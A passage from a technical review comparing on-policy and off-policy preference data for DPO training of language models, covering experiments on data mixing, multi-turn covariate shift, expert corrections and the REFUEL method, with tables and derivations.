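They then sorted the AlpacaEval 2.0 prompts by topic and compared the two copies' length-controlled win rates. The on-policy copy was 5.72 points ahead in math and 7.02 ahead in coding, but 2.85 behind in creative writing and 3.29 behind in personal recommendations. Its advantage did not grow with answer length, so length is an unlikely explanation.

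These differences come from few prompts. A language model sorted AlpacaEval's 805 prompts into 16 categories, an average of about 50 per category. In a category of that size, one prompt accounts for 2 points, so the off-policy lead in creative writing would amount to one or two prompts, and the on-policy lead in coding to three or four. The categories differ in size, but none of the four results is strong evidence alone.

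The pattern is plausible. When a policy attempts the same math problem several times, some answers are right and others contain its typical mistakes, so the pairs train it to avoid those mistakes. Two poems by the same policy may differ very little, while poems by two different models may differ much more.

### An equal mix

Across all prompts, the two sources performed almost equally well. The table gives length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2.0 for Llama and Tülu-3-8B-SFT. HelpSteer2 is a second preference dataset.

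| Training pairs | Tülu, UltraFeedback | Tülu, HelpSteer2 | Llama, UltraFeedback | Llama, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 8.5 | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| Off-policy | 14.2 | 14.7 | 27.9 | 24.8 |
| On-policy | 15.2 | 15.3 | 27.3 | 25.1 |
| Half of each | 20.6 | 21.1 | 29.4 | 29.1 |

The equal mix beat the better single source by 1.5 to 5.9 points. All runs used the same number of pairs, so the gain did not come from extra data. Li and Khashabi report an average improvement of 6.03 points over the single sources, but that figure matches only the two Tülu columns, and the average across all four is about 4.5. On eight other benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and common sense, the mix led by 0.4 to 1.1 points.

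Li and Khashabi also tried to get more variety from the policy alone. They sampled Llama's replies at higher temperatures, which makes unlikely words more common, or prompted it for a reply unlike its earlier ones. Training on the high-temperature replies gave win rates between 26.2% and 26.9%, and training on the prompted ones gave 21.4%. The reward model scored both kinds far below the replies in the mix, so variety seems to help only if the replies are still good.

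Filtering results also suggest that the quality of off-policy data matters. In one test, training used only 10% to 50% of the UltraFeedback pairs. Keeping the pairs with the highest rewards worked better than keeping those the policy was most likely to write, except when half the dataset was kept. Combining the best 40% with an equal amount of on-policy data worked better than the unfiltered mix.

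### The better source depends on the model

Sun and colleagues varied the policy as well as the data. Llama-3-8B-Instruct already had preference training, while Zephyr-7B and the smaller Phi-2 had only supervised fine-tuning. Each model went through two rounds of DPO on UltraFeedback prompts. Each round used either the dataset's replies or two fresh samples per prompt from the current policy, giving four possible sequences. PairRM, a small preference model, labeled all the pairs. The table shows length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2.0.

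| Training data | Llama-3 | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Off-policy | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

In the first round, Llama gained 3.14 points from off-policy pairs and 9.45 from on-policy pairs. Zephyr instead gained more from off-policy pairs (12.65 points) than from on-policy pairs (5.58). Phi-2 gained 0.16 points with off-policy pairs and lost 1.60 with on-policy pairs. Phi-2's changes may be mostly noise, because a win rate near 5% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 0.8 points. But two other weak models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, also scored higher with off-policy pairs in every comparison.

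Zephyr's answers initially averaged 824 characters. After the first round, they averaged 1,903 characters with off-policy data and 1,278 with on-policy data. Part of what Zephyr learned from other models may have been to write fuller answers, which it could not learn as well from its own short samples.

After an off-policy round, however, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own samples and only 3.0 from more off-policy data.

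### Two stages and a test for the boundary

Sun and colleagues explain this pattern by dividing preference training into two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, the policy rarely writes good replies, so it needs diverse pairs to learn what the judge prefers. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it already writes good replies and gains more from high-quality pairs. They place Llama in the fine-tuning stage throughout and Phi-2 in the injection stage throughout, and say Zephyr moved from injection to fine-tuning after its off-policy round.

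They also propose a test to run before each round:

1. Take about 2,000 prompts. For each one, sample two replies from the current policy and take two replies from the off-policy dataset.
2. Have the preference model compare each of the policy's replies with each off-policy reply, which makes four comparisons per prompt.
3. Count the wins. If the off-policy replies win more often, the policy is in the injection stage and should train on off-policy pairs. Otherwise, it should train on its own samples.

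The derivation starts from an imaginary author $\pi_G$ whose probabilities match the judge's preferences:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\log \pi_G(y_1 \mid x) - \log \pi_G(y_2 \mid x)\big).$$

The better data source is the one that more often ranks two replies in the same order as the judge. Sun and colleagues then assume that the policy always assigns a higher likelihood to its own reply than to an off-policy one, and that the off-policy source always assigns a higher likelihood to the off-policy reply. Under this assumption, the better source is the one whose replies the judge prefers more often. In their measurements, models usually assigned higher likelihoods to their own replies, which roughly supports the assumption about the policy.

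Before any training, the policy's replies won 62% of comparisons with off-policy replies for Llama, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2. The published formula defines the score as the off-policy share of wins, but this is probably an error because it would reverse every conclusion. Across five models with three starting points each, the test correctly identified the better source in 14 of 15 cases. It takes about 3% as much computation as one pass of DPO training.

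The prediction was wrong only for Zephyr after an on-policy round. Its replies won 58% of comparisons, but off-policy training then added 8.5 points and on-policy training 5.5. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the quality of Zephyr's replies, which had a length-controlled win rate of only 46% against the off-policy ones in a separate comparison. Which replies are rated better can therefore depend on the judge.

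With another loss function, SLiC-HF, the test was right in eight of nine cases, though one of the eight was almost a tie. Its one error was serious. It recommended on-policy data for Llama after an off-policy round, and Llama's win rate then fell to 12.7%.

### Do the stages explain the results?

The stages are a partly circular explanation. Sun and colleagues define the injection stage as the one in which off-policy data work better, so placing Zephyr in that stage restates its result. The test adds information because a developer can run it before training. But it measures only whether the judge prefers the policy's replies to the dataset's, and it doesn't account for diversity. The simpler rule of training on whichever replies the judge prefers would give the same advice.

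The stage also depends on the dataset, so the same policy can be in one stage with a weak dataset and in the other with a strong one, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. If the policy writes better landlord emails than an old chatbot but worse ones than GPT-4, its stage depends on which of them supplied the data.

One of their experiments suggests that reply quality is not the only factor. They trained Zephyr on pairs in which Llama-3 had written both replies. These replies were off-policy for Zephyr and had a length-controlled win rate of 58.8% against the dataset's chosen replies. Yet in the first round, Llama-3's pairs raised Zephyr's score by only 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for the dataset's pairs. In the second round, after off-policy training, Llama-3's pairs added 8.6 points and the dataset's pairs added only 3.0.

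Sun and colleagues attribute the dataset's early advantage to diversity. However, they measure diversity as the difference in log-probability between the two replies in a pair, which describes contrast within pairs more than variety across the dataset. Replies from two different models may also differ greatly in quality, whereas two samples from Llama are likely to be similar. A larger quality gap, which delta learning relies on, could explain the first-round advantage equally well. The experiment used only Zephyr, so it is not enough to decide between the two explanations.

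### How much the chosen reply matters

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the quality of the chosen reply matters most. They use the solution given earlier for pairs written by two models, which scales each reply's probability under the reference model by $(\pi_w/\pi_l)^{1/\beta}$. Here $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of chosen and rejected replies.

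When $\beta = 1$ and the reference model writes the rejected replies, $\pi_l$ cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the solution is $\pi_w$, so the policy learns to write like the author of the chosen replies. The rejected replies matter less, as long as they differ enough from the chosen ones. For example, if no chosen email insults the landlord, it makes little difference whether the rejected emails do so mildly or crudely.

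They derive a related result for pairs in which another author writes the chosen reply and the current policy writes the rejected one. When $\beta$ is small, the weight $\sigma(-m)$ stays near one half, so the average gradient of the loss is about

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_w}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]\Big).$$

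The average over the policy's own replies is zero, because

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla 1=0.$$

The remaining gradient is that of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen replies, scaled by $\beta/2$. The next term in the approximation pulls the policy back towards the reference model. The two methods performed similarly in experiments. Starting from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, this form of DPO reached 37.6% on AlpacaEval with UltraFeedback prompts, and supervised fine-tuning reached 35.8%. With a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, the scores were 19.0% and 18.7%. A developer who pairs a stronger model's email with the policy's latest attempt is therefore mostly training the policy to imitate the stronger model.

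For their main experiment, Pan and colleagues collected five replies to each prompt and ranked them with a reward model. On UltraFeedback, when they kept the worst reply as the rejected one, changing the chosen reply from the second-worst to the best raised Tülu's AlpacaEval score from 25.8% to 36.5%. When they kept the best reply as the chosen one and varied the rejected reply, scores stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%.

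Improving the chosen replies usually widens the gap between them and the rejected replies, so the researchers also tested the two factors separately. Improving the chosen replies while keeping the gap about the same added 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen replies identical added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

These results support taking the chosen replies from the strongest model available, even if the policy would seldom write them. But Pan and colleagues did not compare equally good replies from different sources, so they did not measure how much it hurts to train on text the policy is unlikely to write. Even good replies teach the policy little if the chosen and rejected ones hardly differ, as can happen when the same strong model writes both, because the ratio in the formula is then close to 1. This may be why Llama's good replies improved Zephyr so little at first,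 and why pairing Qwen's 72B model with its 32B model harmed the policy in Geng and colleagues' experiment.

The results are also consistent with learning from mediocre replies. Tülu's score doubled from 12.7% even when the second-worst reply was chosen over the worst. The chosen replies strictly limit how good the policy can get only in special cases, such as when $\beta = 1$ and the rejected replies come from the reference model. With a smaller $\beta$, the policy can surpass the chosen replies, as it did in the delta-learning experiments.

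Open Assistant 2 contains whole conversations, but Pan and colleagues kept only the opening turns.

### Evidence that the policy's own samples matter

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *CROCO*. They trained two multilingual models, including EuroLLM-9B, on 20,000 English prompts and their translations into six other European languages. For each prompt, the policy generated 64 replies and a reward model scored them. The chosen reply was the one with the highest score. The rejected reply was the one whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the average, which avoids the very worst samples.

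With off-policy pairs instead, the gain was at most 1.7 points, and the paper concludes that on-policy data matter more than the quality of the model that writes the replies. But a smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, wrote the off-policy replies, so the comparison changed both whether the replies were on-policy and the quality of the model that wrote them. Testing the conclusion would require off-policy replies from a stronger model, or ones that the reward model scores as highly as the policy's own.

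The on-policy gains were modest too. On EuroEval, a set of tests in European languages, the 9B model's score changed by -1.3 to +3.6 points in 14 comparisons, and only one gain exceeded 1.2 points. Results on open-ended requests were more consistent. With a Qwen model as the judge and a correction for length, the trained model beat its starting version in 53.8% to 58.4% of comparisons in all seven training languages.

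*CROCO* also contrasts with the claim that DPO mostly imitates the chosen reply. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned EuroLLM-9B on only the highest-scoring of its own samples, separately for each language, and its average EuroEval score fell by 0.8 points. DPO with the same chosen replies plus rejected ones raised the score by 0.7 points. When the policy wrote the chosen reply itself, it has less to learn from imitating it, so the comparison with a worse reply matters more. However, the supervised training used a learning rate 40 times as high as DPO's, which may have caused some of the drop.

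### When the policy's samples lack the lesson

On-policy training can reinforce a good reply only if the policy sometimes writes one. If a good reply has probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ samples contains it is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Suppose the best email to the landlord cites the law on heating repairs, and the policy does this once in 1,000 attempts. With $p=0.001$ and $n=64$, the chance that at least one sample cites the law is $1-0.999^{64}$, or about 6%. With two samples per prompt, as in the experiments of Sun and colleagues, it is 0.2%. It would take 693 samples to have an even chance of getting at least one such email.

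A large dataset makes this less of a problem. With 20,000 similar prompts and 64 samples for each, about 1,240 prompts would have at least one email that cites the law. If the judge scored those emails higher and training raised their share to 1% of replies, 47% of prompts would have an example in the next round. But if the policy started at one in a million, the first round would produce only about one example in total, which is too little to learn from however good the judge was.

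Off-policy data can cover behavior that the policy rarely produces. If the policy cites the law in only one in a million emails, a stronger model that does so routinely can supply an example for every prompt. DPO may still teach the policy only to rank such emails highly, without making it likely to write them. But if off-policy training raises the rate to one in 100, on-policy training can then raise it further using the policy's own samples.

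On-policy data has the advantage for common mistakes. Suppose the policy invents the date of the boiler's failure in 30% of its emails. Many on-policy pairs will then contain one email with the mistake and one without, so training has many chances to correct it. If a stronger model never invents a date, pairs of its replies will contain no example of the mistake. This reasoning fits the findings that Llama gained more from its own samples and the weaker models did better with off-policy data, although none of the experiments measured how often particular habits appeared in the samples.

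### Mixing and ordering the two sources

The best proportion of each source is uncertain. Li and Khashabi found that an equal mix worked better for both Llama and Tülu than the other ratios they tried. Pan and colleagues tested only small amounts of on-policy data. Making 10% of the data on-policy raised Tülu's AlpacaEval score from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen replies were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Increasing the share to 20% brought no further gain in either case. With good chosen replies, mixing in on-policy data also lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, from 58.6 to 56.7.

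In Sun and colleagues' experiments, order mattered even when a model had one round each of off-policy and on-policy data. Zephyr reached 33.3% with off-policy data first and 22.2% with on-policy data first, while Llama reached 40.6% and 36.4%, respectively. One likely reason is that the off-policy round improves the policy, so an on-policy round that follows it uses better samples. Phi-2 and Pythia did slightly better with on-policy data first, but their scores were too low for the differences to mean much.

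Llama did better with two on-policy rounds (44.5%) than with both sources in sequence, while Phi-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B did best with two off-policy rounds. None of these studies compared an equal mix with an off-policy round followed by an on-policy one, so it is unclear whether mixing the sources or using them in sequence makes better use of the same data.

If the policy's replies usually lose to the off-policy ones, it is reasonable to start with filtered off-policy pairs and move towards the policy's own samples once they start to win. Keeping some good off-policy replies in the mix seems sensible for open-ended requests. The developer can repeat the comparison before each round, since it takes little effort. For dialogue, the same comparison would work on replies to recorded histories, but it would not show whether the policy ever reaches those histories in use.

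## Why recorded histories can mislead a model over many turns

When the policy writes new replies to the old landlord transcript, they still follow the old model's two drafts, but in use the policy has to continue from its own drafts. Suppose it invents the date of the boiler's failure in 30% of first drafts, and the old model never did. Then 30% of real conversations reach the second turn with a false date in the history, while none of the training conversations do.

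If the policy writes the wrong date, a user who notices will ask for a correction, which never happens in the recorded transcripts. A user who doesn't notice will ask for something else, and the policy must then catch its own error or copy it into the next draft. This difference between the conversation histories seen in training and those seen in use is called covariate shift. Sampling more replies to the same transcripts does not reduce it.

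### From small deviations to different conversations

Wang and colleagues, who proved the quadratic bound mentioned at the start, compare two policies over a conversation of $H$ turns. One is the old policy $\pi'$ that produced the transcripts, and the other is the learned policy $\pi$. Let $d_t^{\pi}(h)$ be the probability that a conversation with $\pi$ has history $h$ at turn $t$. The proof uses two distances:

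$$\varepsilon_t=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim d_t^{\pi'}}\sum_y\big|\pi(y\mid h)-\pi'(y\mid h)\big|,\qquad \Delta_t=\sum_h\big|d_t^{\pi}(h)-d_t^{\pi'}(h)\big|.$$

The deviation $\varepsilon_t$ measures how differently the policies reply to the old policy's histories, and the shift $\Delta_t$ measures how different their histories are. Both range from 0 (identical) to 2 (no overlap). For example, $\varepsilon_t=0.1$ if the learned policy invents a date in 5% of emails, the old one never does, and they otherwise write alike. The 5% counts twice because emails with invented dates gain that much probability and the other emails lose it.

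The proof has four steps:

1. The user writes the first message before either policy has replied, so $\Delta_1=0$.
2. The probability of a history and reply together is $d_t^{\pi}(h)\,\pi(y\mid h)$. Adding and subtracting $d_t^{\pi'}(h)\,\pi(y\mid h)$ splits the difference between the two policies into a part due to the histories and a part due to the replies. Summed over all histories and replies, these parts come to at most $\Delta_t+\varepsilon_t$.
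3. The same users respond to both policies. Applying the same random rule to two distributions cannot move them further apart, so $\Delta_{t+1}\le\Delta_t+\varepsilon_t$. Repeating this from the first turn gives $\Delta_t\le\varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_{t-1}$.
4. If the reward at each turn lies between $-R$ and $R$, the policies' expected rewards at turn $t$ differ by at most $R(\Delta_t+\varepsilon_t)$.

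Let $J$ be the expected total reward of a conversation. Adding up the turns gives

$$|J(\pi)-J(\pi')|\;\le\;R\sum_{t=1}^{H}(\Delta_t+\varepsilon_t)\;\le\;R\sum_{i=1}^{H}(H-i+1)\,\varepsilon_i.$$

A deviation at turn $i$ counts at that turn and at every later one. With $\varepsilon_i=0.1$ and $R=1$, the limit is $0.1\times(5+4+3+2+1)=1.5$ for five turns and 5.5 for ten, so doubling the length of the conversation nearly quadruples the limit.

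### What the bound leaves open

Wang and colleagues conclude that errors compound quadratically when a policy trains on recorded histories, but their theorem gives only a quadratic upper bound on the gap. The bound applies to the gap's absolute value, so the gap can also favor the learned policy. Preference training is supposed to change the policy, and a policy that never deviated from the old model would have a bound of zero but would not improve.

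The theorem also holds for any two policies, including one trained on its own conversations, so it cannot show whether off-policy or on-policy training works better. That requires an experiment comparing the two, such as the one in the paper by Gao and colleagues that introduced REFUEL.

The same steps give a bound on the error of a test on recorded histories. Suppose a developer scores the learned policy's replies to the old transcripts. In use, the policy would reply to any given history in the same way, but the histories would differ by $\Delta_t$. The total score could therefore be wrong by up to $R\sum_t\Delta_t$, which in the example is at most 1.0 for five turns and 4.5 for ten.

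Whether the actual loss grows quadratically depends on how well the policy recovers from mistakes. Suppose good replies get a reward of 1 and bad ones get 0, the old model always gets 1, and the learned policy makes a mistake 5% of the time. If each mistake affects only its own turn, the expected loss is 0.25 over five turns and 0.5 over ten. If the first mistake also makes every later reply bad, the expected losses are 0.70 and 2.38. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound can be halved to 0.75 and 2.75, so the loss of a policy that never recovers is close to the bound.

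The timing of the reward matters too. If the developer scores the conversation only once, at the end, only the last turn's term remains:

$$|J(\pi)-J(\pi')|\;\le\;R(\Delta_H+\varepsilon_H)\;\le\;R\sum_{i=1}^{H}\varepsilon_i.$$

In the example, this gives a limit of 0.5 for five turns and 1.0 for ten, so the limit grows linearly with the number of turns. This version fits a user who cares only about the final email. It also fits Wang and colleagues' experiments, which reward only the final outcome.

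### Do mistakes lead to more mistakes?

In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) found some direct evidence that histories drift apart. They studied software agents, which fix bugs by reading files, running commands and editing code over many turns. They ran two student models and the expert model the students had learned to imitate on ten bugs, and converted each history into a vector with a text-embedding model. The distance between student and expert histories dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then rose more slowly, while different runs by the expert stayed close to one another. However, this distance does not measure harm, because a student can take a different route and still fix the bug.

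Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether errors in the history cause further errors. They gave models a list of words with a number for each. The user named one word per turn, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The researchers wrote artificial histories with a chosen share of wrong totals. They counted an answer as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong.

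Even with an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, which suggests that length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, and larger models were no less affected. Models that reasoned at length before answering did not show the effect.

Reasoning before answering may not be enough to overcome earlier mistakes on harder tasks. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues put a wrong answer in an earlier assistant turn and had the user repeat the question without correcting it. They also tested wrong answers suggested by the user. These mistakes cut the performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 38% in math and 40% in coding, even though Gemini could reason before answering. Performance fell by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five.

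The repetition makes this a harsh test, since a user who gets a wrong answer five times would usually object. But a user can easily miss a false date in an email to a landlord, and each new draft can repeat it.

### How much earlier replies matter

If a policy barely uses the earlier assistant turns, it matters little who wrote them. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) removed different parts of the history from 350 real conversations of five to ten exchanges. Three open models and GPT-5.2 answered each user turn after the first, and GPT-5 compared these answers with those written from the full history. The table shows how many models did about as well or better with the shorter history, allowing for a small gap in win rates.

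| History kept | Models that stayed on topic | Models that kept their quality |
|---|---|---|
| User turns and one-sentence summaries of the replies | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Last exchange only | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| User turns only | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

One reason is that 36.4% of the later user turns were new requests that made sense on their own. The models usually needed only the gist of earlier replies or the latest exchange.

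Huang and colleagues' main test used recorded histories from commercial chatbots. When they instead gave each model its own earlier replies, two of the four models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, did better with those replies removed. A model's own turns can thus be less useful to it than the recorded ones. This may be because the recorded replies were better written, since they came from GPT-4 and other leading models of their time. The DeepSeek result also depended on the judge seeing the model's reasoning. When the judge saw only final answers, the full history had a slight advantage.

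Earlier replies can also cause errors in later ones. In one example, a user asked for code that plotted data with one method, then asked for a different method, and the model kept a setting that belonged only to the first. An automatic check found problems of this kind in 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 replies (14.3%). When Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier assistant turns with unrelated text of the same length, all 96 cases of the three most common kinds disappeared. Length is therefore unlikely to be the cause, though a model can hardly carry over an error that is no longer in its input.

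Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, studied histories the models had written themselves. A simulated user revealed a task piece by piece, and five models worked on 627 tasks in six families. The researchers then replaced every assistant reply except the last with "Acknowledged" and had the model write the last one again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577.

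The small average combines large effects in both directions. Removing the replies raised scores by 0.223 on function-calling tasks and lowered them by 0.133 on coding. DeepSeek V3.2's overall score fell by 0.149. On tasks scored as right or wrong, the change turned 50.9% of failures into successes and 14.7% of successes into failures. Some of these reversals would probably have happened anyway, because the model had a second attempt.

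In a second experiment, Li and colleagues replaced one assistant reply at a time and let the model rewrite its later replies. Of 237 conversations that had gone worse than the same task given all at once, 63.7% had at least one reply whose replacement helped. But they tried about six replacements per conversation. If each had only a 10% chance of helping by luck, 47% of conversations would still have had at least one success. In a control with 40 conversations, scores averaged 0.085 higher when a reply was replaced than when only the rest of the conversation was rerun. That is better evidence of a real effect, but it covers only one model, Qwen3-14B.

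Neither study trained a model, so neither measures the harm from training on recorded histories. But they suggest that a recorded history is probably harmless before a self-contained question, and riskier when the user is revising a draft or building on earlier code.

### When users respond to replies they never saw

Like Gao and colleagues in the simplified experiment described earlier, Li and colleagues kept the user's messages fixed while changing the assistant's replies. They acknowledge that this leaves out how users would have reacted to the new replies. The problem is limited in their tasks because most user messages supply a planned piece of information. In ordinary dialogue, replaying the user's messages can produce conversations that make no sense.

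Suppose the old model advised the tenant to photograph the boiler, and the tenant answered, "Good idea about the photo, please mention it." The developer then has the current policy rewrite the earlier assistant turns, and the new turns leave out the photo. The tenant's recorded reply now credits the model with advice it never gave. A judge will probably prefer an email that mentions the photo, so training on the pair teaches the policy to accept a false account of the conversation.

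In the earlier notation, the recorded message is a draw from $T(\cdot\mid s_h,y_h^{\text{old}})$, but the history places it after $y_h^{\text{new}}$. The history can include the policy's invented date, but the recorded user never saw that date and so never objects to it, which means the policy gets no practice at handling a correction. If the recorded message is "Perfect, thanks", the user appears to approve the mistake.

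Replay is safest for self-contained requests. If 36.4% of later turns were self-contained, independently of one another, fewer than 2% of conversations with four follow-ups would have only self-contained ones. The real share is probably higher, because some users ask a series of loosely related questions. For other conversations, a developer could stop the replay at the first user message that refers to missing text. A simulated user would avoid the mismatch but add its own errors, for which Wang and colleagues prove a bound of the same form.

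### Do models notice turns they did not write?

Recorded histories might affect a model even when they contain no mistakes, simply because the text is unfamiliar. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) replaced assistant turns in conversations from two public datasets with text from other sources. They then asked 14 models whether a given turn was original, using 2,772 test items. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When asked only to continue the conversation, the models almost never remarked on the replaced turn.

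A model can also react to text it didn't write without identifying that text as foreign. In another experiment, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues found questions on which a model consistently expressed the same preference, such as indie games over blockbusters. They inserted an earlier assistant turn that argued for the opposite preference, then asked for a final answer. In 28% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference but, when asked about the inserted turn, said it was its own.

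Huang and colleagues saw similar confusion in their test with unrelated text. In one reply, GPT-5.2 apologized for the "garbage" in its earlier answers, none of which it had written.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had models process their own answers and those of other models, and calculated the entropy of the next-token predictions, a measure of uncertainty. All five large chat models in the main comparison were most certain when the text was their own. The difference in entropy was close to zero for models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats (units of entropy) at about 70 billion. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the difference was absent before fine-tuning, appeared after supervised fine-tuning and spread to other text formats after DPO.

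Asvin G. and Lindsey argue that this complicates training on inserted text, because the model behaves differently after such text than it naturally would. A policy trained on recorded histories may therefore be learning under slightly unusual conditions, even if the recorded replies are good. However, higher uncertainty is not necessarily worse, and Asvin G. and Lindsey did not test whether it makes training less effective.

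### Letting an expert finish the conversation

DAgger, in which an expert corrects the learner, is the classic remedy for covariate shift. In *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer explains why this is awkward for language-model agents. Asking the expert for a single action at every turn takes a lot of computation because the expert has to reprocess the history each time. It also doesn't produce a finished piece of work to test.

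On-policy expert corrections, the method of Lauffer and colleagues, hand over control only once:

1. The student model starts the task and works on its own.
2. At a random turn, up to the 30th, a stronger model takes over. It receives the student's history, without being told that another model wrote it, and finishes the task.
3. The developer discards runs that fail the software's tests and runs in which a model gets stuck repeating itself.
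4. The student trains by supervised fine-tuning on the expert's turns only. Its own turns stay in the history but are not examples to imitate.

For the landlord email, the student might invent a date in the first draft, and the expert would then have to deal with it in the second. The student would learn how to continue after its mistake without learning to make it.

The main results use a 32-billion-parameter student and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the expert. The table gives the share of bugs fixed on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. "Expert runs" are tasks that the expert completed from the beginning.

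| Further training of the student | Bugs fixed (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2 |
| 3,000 expert runs | 36.0 |
| 961 corrected runs and 961 expert runs | 39.0 |
| 961 corrected runs and 2,000 expert runs | 40.0 |
| Corrected and expert runs, also imitating the student's turns | 31.8 |
| Corrected and expert runs, without removing repetitive runs | 36.4 |

The mix of 1,922 runs beat 3,000 expert runs by 3 points, although that is only 15 bugs. It beat 2,000 expert runs by 23 bugs. A smaller student, with 7 billion parameters, also gained more from corrected runs than from expert runs alone.

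Training on the student's own turns removed almost all of the benefit for the larger model. Fine-tuning it entirely on its own successful runs made it much worse, even with the repetitive runs removed. Here, self-generated histories were useful as input, but the actions in them were poor examples to copy. This isn't evidence against on-policy preference pairs, because they can mark a policy's bad reply as rejected.

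This only partly fixes the problem, because only the expert's first turn follows a history written entirely by the student. Each later expert turn also follows some of the expert's own turns. Lauffer and colleagues note that the method lacks DAgger's theoretical guarantee. They also note that the histories become outdated as the student changes, and repeating the procedure with the updated student would help. They report that later handovers worked better, but the scores for early, middle and late handovers were 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6%, which are too close to confirm this.

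Nam and colleagues' fix is to add synthetic mistakes to the training histories. Models trained this way did 34% to 35% better after bad histories than models trained with ordinary DPO. With reinforcement learning on tasks that have checkable answers, the improvement was 43% to 60%. The method needs no expert, but the developer has to guess which mistakes the policy will make or sample them from the policy.

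Lauffer and colleagues tested expert corrections only on software agents, where automatic tests show whether a run succeeded. In dialogue, a real or simulated user would have to respond to both the policy and the expert, and a person or a reward model would have to judge the result. A developer could turn the handover into a preference pair by choosing the expert's first reply over the policy's reply to the same history. Pan and colleagues' analysis of such pairs suggests that DPO would then mostly teach the policy to imitate the expert, but from histories the policy had reached.

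## Recorded and self-generated histories compared in one experiment

An experiment must change either the history or the replies and keep the other fixed to separate their effects. Gao and colleagues did this with several training methods, including their own, REFUEL ("regressing the relative future"). REFUEL trains the policy on histories and replies that the policy generates, and scores each reply by how the whole conversation turns out.

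### How REFUEL builds a pair

Applied to the landlord email, REFUEL works like this:

1. The developer takes an opening request and picks a random conversation length, from one to five turns, and a random turn within it. Suppose the length is five and the turn is the second.
2. The policy talks with a simulated user for five turns.
3. The developer returns to the second turn and keeps everything before it. The policy writes another second draft, the user responds to that draft, and the conversation again runs to the fifth turn.
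4. A reward model scores both complete conversations.
5. Training changes the policy's probabilities for the two second drafts to match the difference between the scores.

The developer does this for every prompt in the dataset, trains on all the pairs, and can then repeat the process with the updated policy.

Both drafts follow the same history, so they form an ordinary pair for that turn. In each branch, the user's later messages respond to that branch's draft, which avoids the mismatched user turns of a replayed transcript. However, a pair takes five policy replies on average, compared with two when the history comes from a transcript and the pair covers only the last turn.

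### Why the score difference measures long-term value

Let $Q(s,y)$ be the average final score when the policy gives reply $y$ to history $s$ and then carries on as usual. This is the reply's long-term value. Computing it exactly would mean averaging over every way the conversation could continue, but one finished conversation is a random draw from those continuations. If $r$ and $r'$ are the scores of the two finished conversations, then

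$$\mathbb{E}[r-r'] = Q(s,y)-Q(s,y').$$

Suppose the policy can answer the tenant's first request with a draft or by asking how long the boiler has been broken, and every conversation ends with a score of 0.9 or 0.5. After a draft, half the conversations reach 0.9, so the draft's long-term value is 0.7. After the question, three quarters reach 0.9, so the question's value is 0.8.

This difference of 0.1 is an average over pairs of conversations. The question's conversation scores 0.4 higher in 37.5% of pairs, the same in 50%, and 0.4 lower in 12.5%, which gives $0.4\times0.375-0.4\times0.125=0.1$.

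REFUEL uses a loss in which this noise averages out. The derivation follows DPO's, with $Q$ in place of the reward, the current policy $\pi_t$ in place of the reference model, and $1/\eta$ as the price of drifting. The best new policy is proportional to $\pi_t(y\mid s)\,e^{\eta Q(s,y)}$, and the normalizing term cancels as before. REFUEL then minimizes

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid s)}{\pi_t(y\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid s)}{\pi_t(y'\mid s)}\right]-(r-r')\right)^2.$$

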